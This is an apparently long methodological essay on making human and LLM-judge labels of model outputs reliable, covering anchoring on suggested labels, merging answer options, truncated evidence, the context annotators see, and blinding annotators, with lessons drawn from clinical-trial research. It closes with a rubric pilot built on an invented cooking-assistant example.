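*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tests anchoring more cleanly, because it uses the same 200 quotes with and without suggested labels from GPT-4. The quotes came from community conversations in New York about health and COVID vaccination. Five crowdworkers labelled each quote with any of 20 themes that applied, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it. Without suggestions, the overlap between these majority labels and GPT-4's labels was 40%. When other crowdworkers saw GPT-4's labels first, the overlap was 81% to 87%, depending on how the screen presented those labels.

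Schroeder and colleagues then scored GPT-4's own labels against the crowdworkers' majority labels. Its average F1 score, which combines the share of its labels that were right with the share of the right labels it found, was 0.47 against the unaided majority labels and 0.79 against the assisted ones. GPT-4's labels were the same in both comparisons, so the difference came entirely from the crowdworkers' labels. The suggestions also changed what an analyst would conclude about the conversations. Unaided crowdworkers applied the theme "basing decisions on data" to 4 quotes, while those who saw text suggestions applied it to 19.

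The annotators would have had trouble noticing this. Those who saw suggestions reported more confidence in their work and failed check questions no more often than those who didn't. They weren't faster, but they had to answer an extra question about the quality of the suggestions.

This task was highly interpretive, and the unaided crowdworkers agreed only weakly to moderately with one another. Suggestions would probably have less effect on judgements of whether a reply contains the word "vegetarian". The experiment doesn't show that the assisted labels were worse, since GPT-4 may have pointed out themes that people had missed. In *WhoSaidIt*, a study of textual clues to speakers' characteristics, a model identified the Italian remark "Questo non sembra vegetariano!" ("This doesn't look vegetarian!") as a sign that the speaker was vegetarian, after annotators had overlooked it.

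*WhoSaidIt* (2026) also describes a way to get this benefit without the anchoring, in which annotators make their own judgement before they see the model's label. If the team stores both the first label and any revision, it can use the first to measure agreement with the model and the revision to correct oversights. Labels shown to LLM judges need similar care. In *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), judges shifted towards a displayed source label even when the same model had written both summaries.

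### Two answer options or five

In the TREC data, GPT-4o or the annotator chose "partial support" in about five out of six disagreements on the from-scratch topics. This middle label applies whether the passage contains nine of a sentence's ten details or only one.

According to one answer, an age difference was a significant factor in Taylor Swift's break-up with Jake Gyllenhaal, and her relationships with people closer to her own age were less fraught. The quoted part of the passage covers the age difference but not the other relationships. GPT-4o's label was partial support, which seems to fit the definition, while the annotator's was full support. Annotators who look mainly at a sentence's central point will often label it differently from those who check every clause.

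Merging two of the three labels makes the disagreement look smaller. These figures, again calculated from the published totals, show what happens on the from-scratch topics:

| Grouping | Exact agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Full / partial / none | 56% | 0.33 |
| Some support / none | 75% | 0.37 |
| Full support / anything less | 74% | 0.47 |

Percentage agreement rises by almost the same amount either way, partly because two options leave fewer ways to disagree. Kappa rises much more when "full support" is separated from the other ratings. GPT-4o and the annotators therefore agreed more on whether a passage supported everything in a sentence than on whether it supported anything in it.

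Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, found a similar difference in how well two annotators agreed. The study used Minerva-7B, an Italian language model that had repeated false statements from its prompts. Davide and Collovà removed the part of the model's internal activity that corresponded to the false statement and had the model answer again. The annotators then judged whether the new answer was corrected, partly corrected, unchanged, worse, or already correct before the change, without knowing which intervention had produced it. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.54 on the five labels and 0.68 when the labels were merged into "corrected" and "not corrected".

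In one place, the paper gives the five-label kappa as 0.45, which looks like a slip that swaps two digits. The annotators agreed on 68% of the answers, and the final distribution of labels implies chance agreement of about 31%, so

$$\kappa = \frac{0.68-0.31}{1-0.31} \approx 0.54$$

A kappa of 0.45 would require chance agreement of about 42%, which doesn't fit the distribution.

The difference between 0.54 and 0.68 is based on only 25 answers. The two annotators agreed on 17 of them with five labels and on 21 with two. Davide and Collovà attribute the weaker agreement to the rubric rather than the annotators, but two annotators and 25 answers are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

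The binary label is a sensible basis for the conclusions, but it hides part of the result. The intervention corrected 11 of the 25 answers. Of the other 14, five were partly corrected, six were unchanged and three were worse. Someone deciding whether to use the method would want to know about those three, but the label "not corrected" groups them with the five that were partly corrected.

A binary label can also hide that a judge isn't using the scale as people do. In an earlier round, a language model and a person annotated the same answers. Their kappa was 0.76 on the binary label, higher than two people later reached, but only 0.42 on the five labels. The model never chose "worse" or "already correct" in 50 judgements. Davide and Collovà replaced it, but would have had little reason to if they had used only the binary label.

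The same pattern appears in *Beyond the Assistant Turn* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle, 2026), in which models wrote the user's next message in a conversation. An LLM judged whether the message responded to what had come before and chose one of eight descriptions for it, such as a repeat of the user's earlier prompt. The judge's kappa with blinded human annotators was 0.73 on the yes-or-no question but 0.48 on the eight descriptions. Shekkizhar and colleagues didn't measure how well the annotators agreed with one another, so the lower figure may reflect categories that people can't apply consistently either.

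Collecting five labels is safer than collecting two if the annotators have time, because a team can merge five into two afterwards but can't do the reverse. The team should choose the cutoff for merging before it sees the results, since the TREC figures show that this choice can change kappa by 0.10.

### How much of the evidence is visible

An error in what a judge sees can reverse the result of a comparison. *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (Cochran, 2026) compared two ways for a model to answer questions about 24 research papers, using either an ordinary RAG system that retrieved passages from the papers or a wiki that a model had compiled from them in advance. After the answers were split into individual claims, GPT-5.4 judged whether the passages cited for each claim supported it. At first, the wiki's cited claims appeared to be supported about twice as often as the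 RAG system's.

The scoring script kept only the first 1,500 characters of each passage. The RAG system's passages were about 2,500 characters long and the wiki's about 430, so the cut affected 128 of the 132 cited RAG claims and none of the wiki's 241. Cochran discovered the error after two annotators, who saw the full passages, labelled 50 claims from each system. The annotators agreed on 94 of the 100 claims, but the scorer matched them on only 17 of the 50 RAG claims.

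| Share of cited claims labelled as supported | RAG | Wiki |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, passages cut | 18.9% | 40.2% |
| GPT-5.4, full passages | 53.8% | 41.5% |
| First annotator, sample of 50 each | 78% | 78% |
| Second annotator, sample of 50 each | 78% | 86% |

A consistency check would not have revealed that the scorer was judging claims against the wrong evidence. When Cochran reran it on the cut passages, it gave the same verdict on 113 of the 132 RAG claims. A second judge given the same passages might also have agreed with it.

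Full passages resolved only part of the disagreement. The corrected scorer matched the annotators on 69 and 65 of the 100 claims, below the 70% that Cochran had required in advance. In almost all the remaining disagreements, the annotators chose "supported" and the scorer chose "partial", even though both had instructions to be strict about that boundary. GPT-4o also chose the middle label more often than the annotators did at TREC, but two studies are too few to show that LLM judges generally do this.

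Thakur and colleagues showed annotators and GPT-4o only the first passage cited for each sentence, because systems could cite up to 20 and checking them all would have cost too much. One sentence about Taylor Swift's relationship with John Mayer cited three passages, and both labellers found partial support in the first. The other two may have supported the rest of the sentence. The labels therefore measure support from the first citation only, which may be less than the support from all the citations together.

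Labels that require more interpretation also depend on what annotators can see, but more evidence doesn't always increase agreement. Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2024), in *Context Does Matter*, asked crowdworkers to judge responses from 40 conversations about films. Some saw none of the earlier conversation, some saw part and others saw all of it. They judged separately whether a recommendation was relevant to the user's request and how useful the response was.

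| Earlier conversation shown | Kappa, relevance | Kappa, usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Part | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| All | 0.70 | 0.56 |

Annotators gave more positive labels when they saw less of the conversation. Siro and colleagues suggest that people give a response the benefit of the doubt when they see nothing that counts against it. An evaluator who shows annotators only the assistant's last reply may therefore overestimate how well the assistant handled what the user told it earlier.

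When rating usefulness, annotators also saw the user's next message, which the full conversation sometimes contradicted. For example, an assistant might recommend a film that had already come up, and the user might then say they planned to watch it. The recommendation looks successful to annotators who see only the last exchange, but those who see the whole conversation will disagree about whether to count the repetition against the assistant.

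Agreement within each group also hid how much the labels had changed. The kappas for usefulness were 0.64 in the group that saw no earlier conversation and 0.56 in the group that saw all of it, which many teams would accept. But the two groups gave the same response the same label only about 15% of the time.

Annotators may not need the whole conversation. When Siro and colleagues added only the user's original request, found by searching for phrases such as "looking for", kappa was 0.75 for relevance and 0.71 for usefulness. When they added GPT-4's description of what the user wanted instead, kappa was 0.51 and 0.53. In the soup example, showing the line "I don't eat meat" might work better than a summary of the user's tastes. But kappa measures agreement, and Siro and colleagues warn that the label people agreed on may not have been the most accurate one.

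Context can also give evaluators a standard to judge by. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2025) had people and LLM judges compare responses to requests that left out important details, such as a request for help with a pumpkin pie. When the evaluators saw details about the user, such as dietary restrictions, their agreement rose by 3 to 10 percentage points. They also paid more attention to content and less to style, and the model they preferred could change. A language model invented the user details, so the experiment shows that stating a user's needs makes judgements more consistent, but not that real users would agree with those judgements.

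### What the question asks

An annotator who knows a topic well may mark a true statement as supported even though the passage doesn't contain it. Thakur and colleagues suspect that this caused some of the wrong "full support" labels. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2023) had earlier proposed a standard whose wording addresses this problem, "attributable to identified sources" (AIS). A statement meets it if a reader would accept the statement with "according to the source" in front of it.

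Suppose a travel guide praises Berlin's nightlife but doesn't mention that the city is the capital. "Berlin is the capital of Germany" is true, but "According to this guide, Berlin is the capital of Germany" is false. The added words direct the annotator's attention to the guide instead of the world. The label still only records whether the guide supports the statement, not whether the model used the guide to produce it.

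The prompt given to GPT-4o at TREC included a version of this test, which was to judge whether it would be accurate to say "according to the citation". The annotator still has to turn a recommendation such as "Try lentil soup" into a statement before applying the test.

A careful definition doesn't guarantee that annotators will follow it. The TREC rubric reserved "no support" for passages that were "completely irrelevant" and supported no part of the sentence. GPT-4o's prompt left out the first condition, which should have made the label easier for GPT-4o to choose. Yet on the topics that annotators labelled from scratch, they chose it 35% of the time and GPT-4o chose it 18% of the time.

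The name of an answer option can mislead annotators too. Davide and Collovà renamed one of their five labels from "no regression" to "already correct". The label meant that the model's answer had been correct before the intervention, but annotators sometimes read "no regression" as "the answer did not get worse", which also describes an unchanged wrong answer.

Cochran's study offers some evidence that concrete criteria are easier to apply. Two LLM judges scored 26 answers from 1 to 10 on four criteria. Their scores for "groundedness", or how well the claims in an answer trace back to the sources, had a rank correlation of only 0.04. The correlation was 0.81 for a more concrete criterion, how well an answer connected findings from at least two papers. Cochran points out that the study had few criteria and didn't vary their wording, so something else may explain the difference. For example,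 one judge gave nearly every answer a high score for groundedness, which left little variation to correlate.

The order of questions may also affect the labels, although the closest recent evidence comes from a questionnaire rather than from labels of model outputs. *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026) had Gemini answer 36 survey questions in the role of more than 1,100 invented people. Shuffling the questions, with the wording and the model unchanged, raised the average scores on its five-point scales by 0.05 to 0.30 points. The shuffle mixed the five-point questions, which had been grouped together, with yes-or-no questions.

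A team that asks an LLM judge about mention, acknowledgement and appropriateness in a single prompt could have the same problem. After saying that a reply mentions the user's diet, the judge may be more likely to say that it also gives the diet as a reason. *Architectural Vulnerability and Reliability Challenges in AI Text Annotation* (2025) suggests borrowing checks from survey research. A team can shuffle the questions and answer options, and reverse the wording of some questions. If a judge answers yes to both "Does the reply give the diet as a reason?" and "Does the reply leave the diet out of its reasons?", at least one of the answers is wrong.

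### How much text each label covers

A "partial support" label often means a sentence contains more than one claim. If annotators judge the age difference and the other relationships separately, the Gyllenhaal sentence becomes one supported claim and one unsupported claim, and they no longer need the middle label.

*LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) gives guidelines for checking long summaries against their sources. It compares ratings of whole summaries with scores combined from judgements of smaller pieces, such as clauses. In one comparison, the standard deviation between annotators' scores was 18.5 points for whole summaries and 6.8 points for smaller pieces.

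Some of that improvement comes from averaging. Suppose a summary has 25 clauses, all of them supported, and each annotator mislabels one clause in ten at random. Their scores will have a standard deviation of only about 6 points, but they will often disagree about which clauses are unsupported. Small units can therefore give a summary a stable score even when the labels for its individual claims are unreliable.

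Using smaller units also doesn't stop every judge from choosing the middle label. Each of Cochran's claims was supposed to make one specific assertion. One annotator labelled 10 of the 100 sampled claims "partial" and the other labelled 3, but GPT-5.4, given full passages, used that label for 31% of the RAG system's cited claims and 51% of the wiki's.

Splitting a reply into claims also takes judgement. Cochran had Claude Opus 4.7 do it, and nobody checked the claims against the original replies. If a reply describes lentil soup as "usually" suitable for vegetarians and Claude drops "usually", the annotator labels a claim that isn't in the reply.

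## What does blinding annotators achieve?

What annotators know about a reply before they read it can change how they label it, even if the rubric is clear and they see all the evidence. Suppose a team asks an assistant what to cook on a cold evening, and half of the runs have a note in memory that the user is vegetarian. One reply is "Try a hearty lentil soup with warm bread", which could reflect either the note or just the weather. Under the rubric, annotators judge whether the reply takes the user's diet into account. Those who know that the assistant had the note will probably say it does, because the soup contains no meat, while those who know that it had no note will probably say it doesn't, because lentil soup is a common choice in cold weather.

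An annotator who hopes the company's new memory feature will succeed may also give the soup the benefit of the doubt. Medical researchers call this observer bias. *Blinding outcome assessors in randomised controlled trials of psychological interventions* (2026) describes it as a conscious or unconscious bias in the people who assess patients, often in favour of the new treatment. Blinding removes the knowledge that leads to this bias and leaves annotators with only the text and the rubric.

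### Biased annotators can agree more

Suppose the note makes no difference to the assistant's replies. The team collects 100 replies with the note and 100 without. Each batch contains 20 replies that clearly consider the diet, 50 that clearly don't, and 30 that are ambiguous. Blinded annotators answer yes to half of the ambiguous replies in each batch. Annotators who know which replies were written with the note answer yes to 80% of the ambiguous replies in that batch and 20% in the other. All the annotators work independently.

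| | Blinded annotators | Annotators who know which replies had the note |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" labels, replies with the note | 35 of 100 | 44 of 100 |
| "Yes" labels, replies without the note | 35 of 100 | 26 of 100 |
| Apparent effect of the note | 0 points | 18 points |
| Agreement between two annotators | 85% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.67 | 0.79 |

The unblinded annotators find an effect that doesn't exist. They also agree with each other more than the blinded annotators do, because they use the same outside knowledge to settle ambiguous cases. A team that looked only at kappa would therefore prefer the unblinded labels.

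Adding annotators reduces random disagreement but can make this bias worse. If five unblinded annotators vote on each reply, the majority will answer yes to about 94% of the ambiguous replies with the note and 6% of those without it. The apparent effect then grows from 18 points to about 27. Asking the same person to label the replies again doesn't expose the bias, because they know about the note both times.

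Blinded labels are still subjective, and the annotators in this example are more or less guessing on 30 replies in each batch. But if only the text can influence them, a difference between the batches that is too large for chance must come from the text. A team can therefore use even a vague label to compare conditions. If blinded annotators apply the label "attentive" to 50 of the 100 replies written with the note, and to only 30 of the 100 written without it, the note almost certainly changed the replies, whatever the annotators mean by "attentive".

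### Evidence from clinical trials

Researchers have measured observer bias in randomised trials, in which chance decides who receives a treatment and an assessor then judges how each patient is doing. *Reporting Methods of Blinding in Randomized Trials Assessing Nonpharmacological Treatments* (Boutron, Guittet and colleagues, 2007) mentions one trial in which neurologists who knew which patients had received the treatment found an apparent benefit, but blinded neurologists did not.

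To combine results from many trials, researchers often use a ratio of odds ratios. The odds of still being ill are the number of patients who are still ill divided by the number who aren't. An odds ratio divides the odds in the treated group by the odds in the control group. Suppose blinded assessors judge that 40 of 100 treated patients and 50 of 100 untreated patients are still ill. Their odds ratio is (40/60) / (50/50), or about 0.67. Unblinded assessors see the same patients and count only 30 of the treated ones as still ill, which gives (30/70) / (50/50), or about 0.43. Then

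$$\text{ratio of odds ratios} = \frac{\text{odds ratio, unblinded}}{\text{odds ratio, blinded}} = \frac{0.43}{0.67} \approx 0.64$$

A ratio of 1 means that blinding made no difference. A ratio below 1 means that the treatment looked better without blinding.

*Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* (Page, Higgins and colleagues, 2016) reports the same figure as this example, 0.64, for subjective yes-or-no outcomes, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.43 to 0.96. The figure comes from a single study that compared blinded and unblinded assessments of the same outcome within each trial. This design is strong because the patients and treatments were the same in both assessments, so differences between trials can't explain the result. But the interval is wide, and the true bias could be anything from very large to almost nothing.

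The bias need not favour the new treatment. One group of trials compared an oral form of a drug for an eye infection with the intravenous form as the control. The equivalent ratio in these trials was 1.33, with an interval from 0.98 to 1.82, so unblinded assessors may have favoured the control. That would make sense if assessors lean towards whichever treatment they expect to work better.

When Page and colleagues pooled four studies that mixed subjective and objective outcomes, the ratio was 1.01. This doesn't show that unblinded assessors distort only subjective outcomes, because those four studies compared blinded trials with other, unblinded trials, so the design differed as well as the outcomes. BRANDO, an analysis in the same review, gives a fairer comparison because it applied one method to every type of outcome. It examined double blinding, which hides the treatment from patients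 as well as from staff or assessors. The ratio for trials without double blinding was 0.77 for subjective outcomes, 0.91 for objective outcomes other than death, and 1.07 for deaths. These ratios follow the expected order, although their intervals overlap.

Later studies give a less clear result. *Association Between Risk-of-Bias Assessments and Results of Randomized Trials in Cochrane Reviews* (Savović, Turner and colleagues, 2017) reports on ROBES, a project that analysed 2,443 trials. The ratio for trials with absent or unclear blinding was 0.87 overall, and 0.83 for both subjective outcomes and deaths. An assessor's hopes can hardly change whether a patient has died, so something else about the unblinded trials probably contributed, such as the care that patients received. ROBES also relied on judgements of blinding by many different review teams, which may have made real differences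 between types of outcome harder to detect.

ROBES found that the bias varied more from trial to trial when outcomes were subjective. This matters because a team can't correct for a bias of unknown size and direction. *Blinding in Clinical Trials* (2021) warns that no analytical technique can reliably correct such bias afterwards.

*The impact of blinding on trial results* (Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 47 studies and rated the certainty of its main findings as low to moderate. *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) looked at side effects instead of benefits. The table shows the results for unblinded assessors.

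| Review | Comparison | Ratio of odds ratios (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Page and colleagues | Within the same trials, subjective outcomes | 0.64 (0.43 to 0.96) |
| Page and colleagues | Between trials, mixed outcomes | 1.01 (0.90 to 1.13) |
| Pitre and colleagues | Within the same trials | 0.86 (0.81 to 0.92) |
| Pitre and colleagues | Between trials | 0.82 (0.71 to 0.96) |
| Pitre and colleagues | Between trials, adjusted for other trial features | 1.04 (0.88 to 1.22) |
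| Xu and colleagues | Between trials, harms of medicines | 1.00 (0.94 to 1.07) |

The adjusted figure of 1.04 comes from one study, and Pitre and colleagues rate its certainty as very low. They rate the certainty of the within-trial comparison as moderate. In the example above, that comparison's ratio of 0.86 would mean that unblinded assessors count about 36 treated patients as still ill instead of 40.

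Xu and colleagues found that blinding the assessors made no difference to estimates of harm, but blinding patients or their carers did, with a ratio of 0.68 for each. This distinction matters for labelling because an annotator's knowledge can't change a reply the model has already written, whereas a patient who knows the treatment may behave differently or report different symptoms. The closest parallel to labelling is therefore the comparison of assessors within the same trial, and both of those results suggest a bias. Medical data can't show how large the bias would be for labels of model replies.

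### What counts as a subjective outcome?

Part of the confusion comes from the word "subjective". Moustgaard, Bello and colleagues (2014), in *Subjective and objective outcomes in randomized clinical trials*, found 90 methodological publications that classified outcomes, and these defined a subjective outcome in three different ways:

- It depends on the assessor's judgement, as when a doctor decides whether a rash has improved.
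- The patient reports it, as with the number of cigarettes smoked in a week.
- Only the patient can perceive it, as with pain.

The definitions conflict on easy cases. A cigarette count is subjective under the second definition but not the third, since a companion could count the cigarettes too. Moustgaard and colleagues also read 200 trial reports from 2012. Twelve described outcomes as "subjective" or "objective", and none of those twelve defined the term.

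The large reviews also differ on which outcomes count as objective. Pitre and colleagues count hospitalisation as objective. Savović and colleagues call hospital admission "semi-objective", because the record is accurate but someone's judgement led to the admission. Reviews that disagree about whether bias is worse for subjective outcomes may be classifying the outcomes differently.

The definition about the assessor's judgement is the relevant one for labels of model replies. It also suggests leaving the assessor less to judge when blinding is impossible.

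### Changing the question when blinding is impossible

*Reducing bias in open-label trials where blinded outcome assessment is not feasible* (Kahan, Cro and colleagues, 2014) describes two British trials that did this. TRIGGER compared two blood-transfusion policies for patients with bleeding in the upper digestive tract. Each hospital followed one policy for all its patients, so all its staff knew which one it was. The main outcome was whether a patient bled again.

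Doctors often infer new bleeding from signs such as vomited blood or a sudden fall in haemoglobin. This leaves room for bias, for example when they decide whether vomited blood is "fresh" enough to indicate a new bleed (Kahan and Jairath, 2015, *Can we reduce bias in open-label trials*). The TRIGGER team therefore counted further bleeding only if doctors confirmed an active bleed by endoscopy, surgery or radiology. This stricter rule may have missed further bleeding in a few patients who were too ill for such a procedure.

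An objective measure can still be a poor one. Reading a haemoglobin level takes little judgement, but Kahan and colleagues point out that a patient can lose a lot of blood before the level falls. Counting the word "vegetarian" has a similar weakness, since it misses every reply in which the assistant leaves out meat without using the word.

The other trial, TAPPS, kept some judgement but limited who could make it. It compared two treatments for fluid around the lungs, and the outcome was whether the patient needed another drainage procedure. If an X-ray showed that fluid filled at least a third of the space around the lung, the patient's own doctor could order the procedure. Otherwise the doctor needed the agreement of a colleague who didn't know which treatment the patient had received. If they disagreed, the chief investigator, who was also blinded, decided.

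A labelling team could use this arrangement when its main annotator has to know the condition, perhaps because the same person ran the experiment. A written rule would settle the clear cases, such as replies that recommend beef stew. The other replies would go to a second annotator who doesn't know which ones were written with the note.

### What a team can hide

| What to hide | How it could sway an annotator | What the annotator can see instead |
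|---|---|---|
| Which model wrote the reply | A model with a good reputation gets the benefit of the doubt | A code that doesn't always stand for the same model |
| Whether the input contained the information | An ambiguous reply looks like use | Replies from both conditions in random order |
| An automatic label | The annotator stays close to it | Nothing until the annotator has recorded a label |
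| The result that the team hopes for | Borderline cases go the team's way | A neutral description of the task |
| Which of two candidate facts the input contained | A vague phrase counts as the supplied fact | Both facts in random order |

The last row applies to twin inputs, such as those in Zhang's role-play study, where annotators saw both candidate facts. Suppose the hidden fact is either a church or a stairwell, and ten of every 100 replies mention only "an old building". An annotator who knows the hidden fact may count the phrase as the church in one version and the stairwell in the other, which adds ten points to net use. A blinded annotator has to treat the phrase the same way in both versions, so its effect on net use cancels out.

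Hiding the hypothesis takes more thought, because annotators will wonder what the task is for. Boutron and colleagues describe a trial of whether breastfeeding relieves pain in newborn babies. Two trained observers scored videos of the babies without knowing the hypothesis, because the researchers had told them the aim was to assess how well their scores agreed in four situations. A labelling team often doesn't need a cover story. An instruction such as "Read these replies about food and answer the questions" is true and doesn't reveal what the team hopes to find.

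Blinding the annotators isn't enough if someone who knows the condition prepares what they read. Kahan and colleagues give the example of a blinded committee that judges side effects from a summary by an unblinded researcher, who may have exaggerated or downplayed some details. The same could happen if a team member who knows which replies had the note selects the excerpts or splits the replies into claims. It is safer to show annotators the whole reply, or to have someone who is also blinded prepare the excerpts.

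### Two recent labelling protocols

Some information has to stay hidden only for a while. Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, tested models on 615 questions from business-school cases. An LLM judge scored each answer against an automatically written rubric. To check the rubrics and scores, three annotators with grading experience went through seven steps:

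1. They judged whether the question and the instructor's solution were usable.
2. They wrote their own rubric before seeing the model's answer.
3. They read the answer and graded it with their own rubric.
4. They saw the automatic rubric and rated it.
5. They saw the automatic score, with the judge's reasoning, and rated it.
6. They compared the two rubrics.
7. They compared the two scores.

This staged unblinding does more than asking for a label before showing the automatic one, because it also keeps the automatic rubric from influencing the criteria annotators use. Someone who has already read that rubric may struggle to think of criteria it leaves out.

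On the ten answers that all three annotators graded, before they saw the automatic scores, their own scores were within ten points of the automatic score 40% of the time, and two annotators' scores were within ten points of each other 46.7% of the time. After the annotators saw the automatic scores, they rated 96% of them acceptable or mainly acceptable. A grader can accept a score that they wouldn't have given, but the annotators may also have been anchoring on the judge's reasoning. A team that had asked only for the ratings could not have noticed the difference.

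In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) had four models explain what certain parts of small neural networks do and plan experiments to test their explanations. Two annotators rated the results independently, without ever being told which model had produced them. The screen showed names such as "Agent A", which did not always stand for the same model, so the annotators couldn't carry an opinion of one model over to the next item.

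| What the annotators judged | Kappa, first set (two models) | Kappa, second set (four models) |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the model identified the network's overall task | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Whether it described a part's role correctly | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Whether its planned experiment would test its hypothesis | 0.46 | 0.37 |

The same two people, under the same blinding, agreed almost perfectly on some judgements and fairly weakly on others. For the task and the role, they could compare the model's text with a reference answer. For the experiment, they had to decide how directly a plan tested a claim. Hiding the models' names may well have made the ratings fairer, but it couldn't make this question clearer. Khan and colleagues attribute the lower agreement to the question's subjectivity, and they left the question out of their benchmark's official measures.

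Neither study had a group of unblinded annotators, so neither shows how much blinding changed the labels. Experiments that showed annotators a suggested label, such as Schroeder and colleagues' test of GPT-4's suggestions, offer related evidence, but a suggested label is a stronger nudge than the name of a model. A team could measure the effect of blinding on its own task by randomly splitting its annotators into two groups, giving both the same replies, and telling only one group which replies were written with the note. If the informed group finds that the note had a larger effect, the difference is observer bias.

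### Limits of blinding

Even when annotators aren't told whether the assistant had a note about the user, a reply can make it fairly obvious, as in "Since you're vegetarian, try lentil soup." This does little harm to the label for that reply, because its use of the note is unambiguous, but it can bias the labels for ambiguous replies. If the assistant writes longer or warmer answers whenever it has a note, annotators may learn this pattern from the obvious replies and use it to judge the ambiguous ones.

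Such clues are harder to hide in text than in medicine. Some trials in the review by Boutron and colleagues used a hat or a sham dressing to cover a scar that would have shown which treatment a patient had received. The assessor could still examine everything that mattered. But if a team deletes "Since you're vegetarian" from a reply, it removes what the annotator is supposed to label. Removing a model's name or making the formatting uniform is usually safe, as long as annotators aren't asked to judge them.

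Removing names may not be enough to blind LLM judges. Khan and colleagues note that these judges can favour text from their own model, and tested GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for this bias. When assessing whether an explanation identified the right task, each judge scored its own model five or six percentage points higher than the other judge did. Neither judge consistently favoured its own model across the study's two measures, and both produced the same ranking on the task-identification measure. As a precaution, the study used the lower of the two judges' scores for each item.

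Some labels require information that a team might prefer to hide. Nobody can judge whether a passage supports a statement without reading the passage, and an LLM judge can't recognise an indirect acknowledgement of a hint without seeing the hint. The team can still hide other things, such as which system cited the passage. It can also mix in reasoning from runs without the hint and show the judge the same hint text beside every item. The team can then count the judge's false alarms, which are any acknowledgements it finds in the runs without the hint.

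Blinding also can't supply evidence that the text lacks. In the Berlin example, a blinded annotator can't tell any better than an unblinded one whether the model needed the document. Blinding only keeps the annotator's guess from being biased towards the result the team wants. It also doesn't fix an unclear rubric. The annotators in the Minerva-7B study were blinded, and they still misread one of the labels.

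### Checking whether the blinding held

An obvious way to check whether blinding worked is to ask annotators to guess what the team hid. Few medical researchers check whether their blinding worked. Boutron and colleagues examined 123 trial reports that described a method of blinding, and only 21 (17%) had assessed its success.

In the soup experiment, annotators would guess for each reply whether the assistant had the note. With equal numbers of replies from each condition, annotators with no useful clue would be right about half the time. A result near 50% is reassuring because annotators who can't tell the conditions apart have little chance to favour one.

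A higher figure is difficult to interpret, because the note may have changed the replies. Suppose the note raises the share of meatless recommendations from 40% to 80%. An annotator who guesses "note" for every meatless dish and "no note" for every other dish will be right for 80% of the replies with the note and 60% of those without it, or 70% overall. This annotator beats chance only because of the effect that the team set out to measure. If teams threw out their labels whenever annotators guessed well, they would discard the experiments in which the information had the largest effect.

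Asking annotators why they made each guess helps separate the two explanations. An answer like "It suggested lentils" points to the effect itself, while "the replies with a note always start with a greeting" points to a clue that the team may be able to remove. The team should ask only after all the labelling is finished, since annotators who expect the question will start looking for signs of the condition as they read. A team can also ask a separate group of people instead, so the annotators never learn that there was anything to guess.

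## How can a team find out which of its labels are observable?

Blinding keeps outside knowledge from swaying the labels, but a team still has to find out how much each label depends on interpretation. It can do this with a pilot before it pays for the full set:

1. Write down the claim that the label should support, and ask what evidence would settle it.
2. Split any question that asks two things at once.
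3. Have blinded annotators label a pilot sample independently.
4. Sort their disagreements by source.
5. Tighten the rule and have annotators label fresh items.
6. Change the screen or the wording and see whether the labels move.
7. Send claims of dependence to a test with altered inputs.

Suppose the team behind the cooking assistant wants to know how well it handles stored diets. The team collects 100 replies to users whose stored note is "The user is vegetarian". Some of these users asked what to cook for themselves, some what to cook for guests, and some about trains. The draft rubric has one question, "Did the assistant use the note appropriately?" All the data in this example are invented.

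### Writing and splitting the question

The draft question combines three claims, about mention, dependence and appropriateness. For each one, the team asks what an annotator would have to see to be sure of the answer. An annotator can tell whether the reply mentions the diet by reading it. To find out whether the note changed the reply, the team has to compare it with replies written with a different note, so it leaves this question for the last step. Evidence can't settle whether the reply was appropriate until someone decides how the assistant should behave.

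The pilot rubric therefore has two questions:

- "Names the diet": does the reply contain "vegetarian" or one of the listed equivalents?
- "Used it appropriately": did the assistant treat the diet as it should have, whether by considering it or by leaving it out?

Van der Kuil, Coimbra and colleagues (2026) found that splitting and rewording questions helped when they tested a real checklist in *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal*. The checklist has 21 yes-or-no items for judging how well researchers report one kind of statistical study. Five language models applied it to 38 studies of post-traumatic stress that experts had already rated. On the worst item, the models matched the experts only about 10% of the time. Random answers would have matched about half the time, so the models must have consistently read that item differently from the experts.

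Van der Kuil and colleagues then rewrote the checklist. They replaced vague terms with concrete ones, split double questions, removed follow-ups that depended on an earlier answer, and asked only about things a paper would normally state. A double question such as "Were confounders identified and controlled for?" has no good answer for a study that identified confounders but did not control for them.

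Agreement with the experts rose, whether or not it was corrected for chance. Part of the gain may come from the narrower scope of the new items, which leave out whatever a paper only implies. The experts had answered the old items for these 38 studies, so the researchers had to map those answers onto the new items.

### Running the pilot

Ana and Ben label all 100 replies separately, without knowing which version of the assistant wrote them.

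| | Names the diet | Used it appropriately |
|---|---|---|
| Both say yes | 48 | 45 |
| Both say no | 50 | 25 |
| Only Ana says yes | 1 | 15 |
| Only Ben says yes | 1 | 15 |
| Percentage agreement | 98% | 70% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.96 | 0.38 |

Kappa alone doesn't show that a label is observable, so the team also asks the annotators to underline the words that decided each answer. For "names the diet", they can nearly always do this. The two mismatches are also easy to explain, because Ben overlooked "meat-free" in the last line of one reply and counted "plant-based", which isn't on the list, in another.

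| Pilot result | What it suggests | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| High kappa, and the annotators underline the same words | The label is observable under this rule | Use it |
| High kappa, but no words decide the answer | The annotators may share a guess | Rewrite the rule around something in the text, or test the claim another way |
| Low kappa, and nearly all the answers are the same | The sample has too few examples of the rarer answer | Add replies that are likely to get it |
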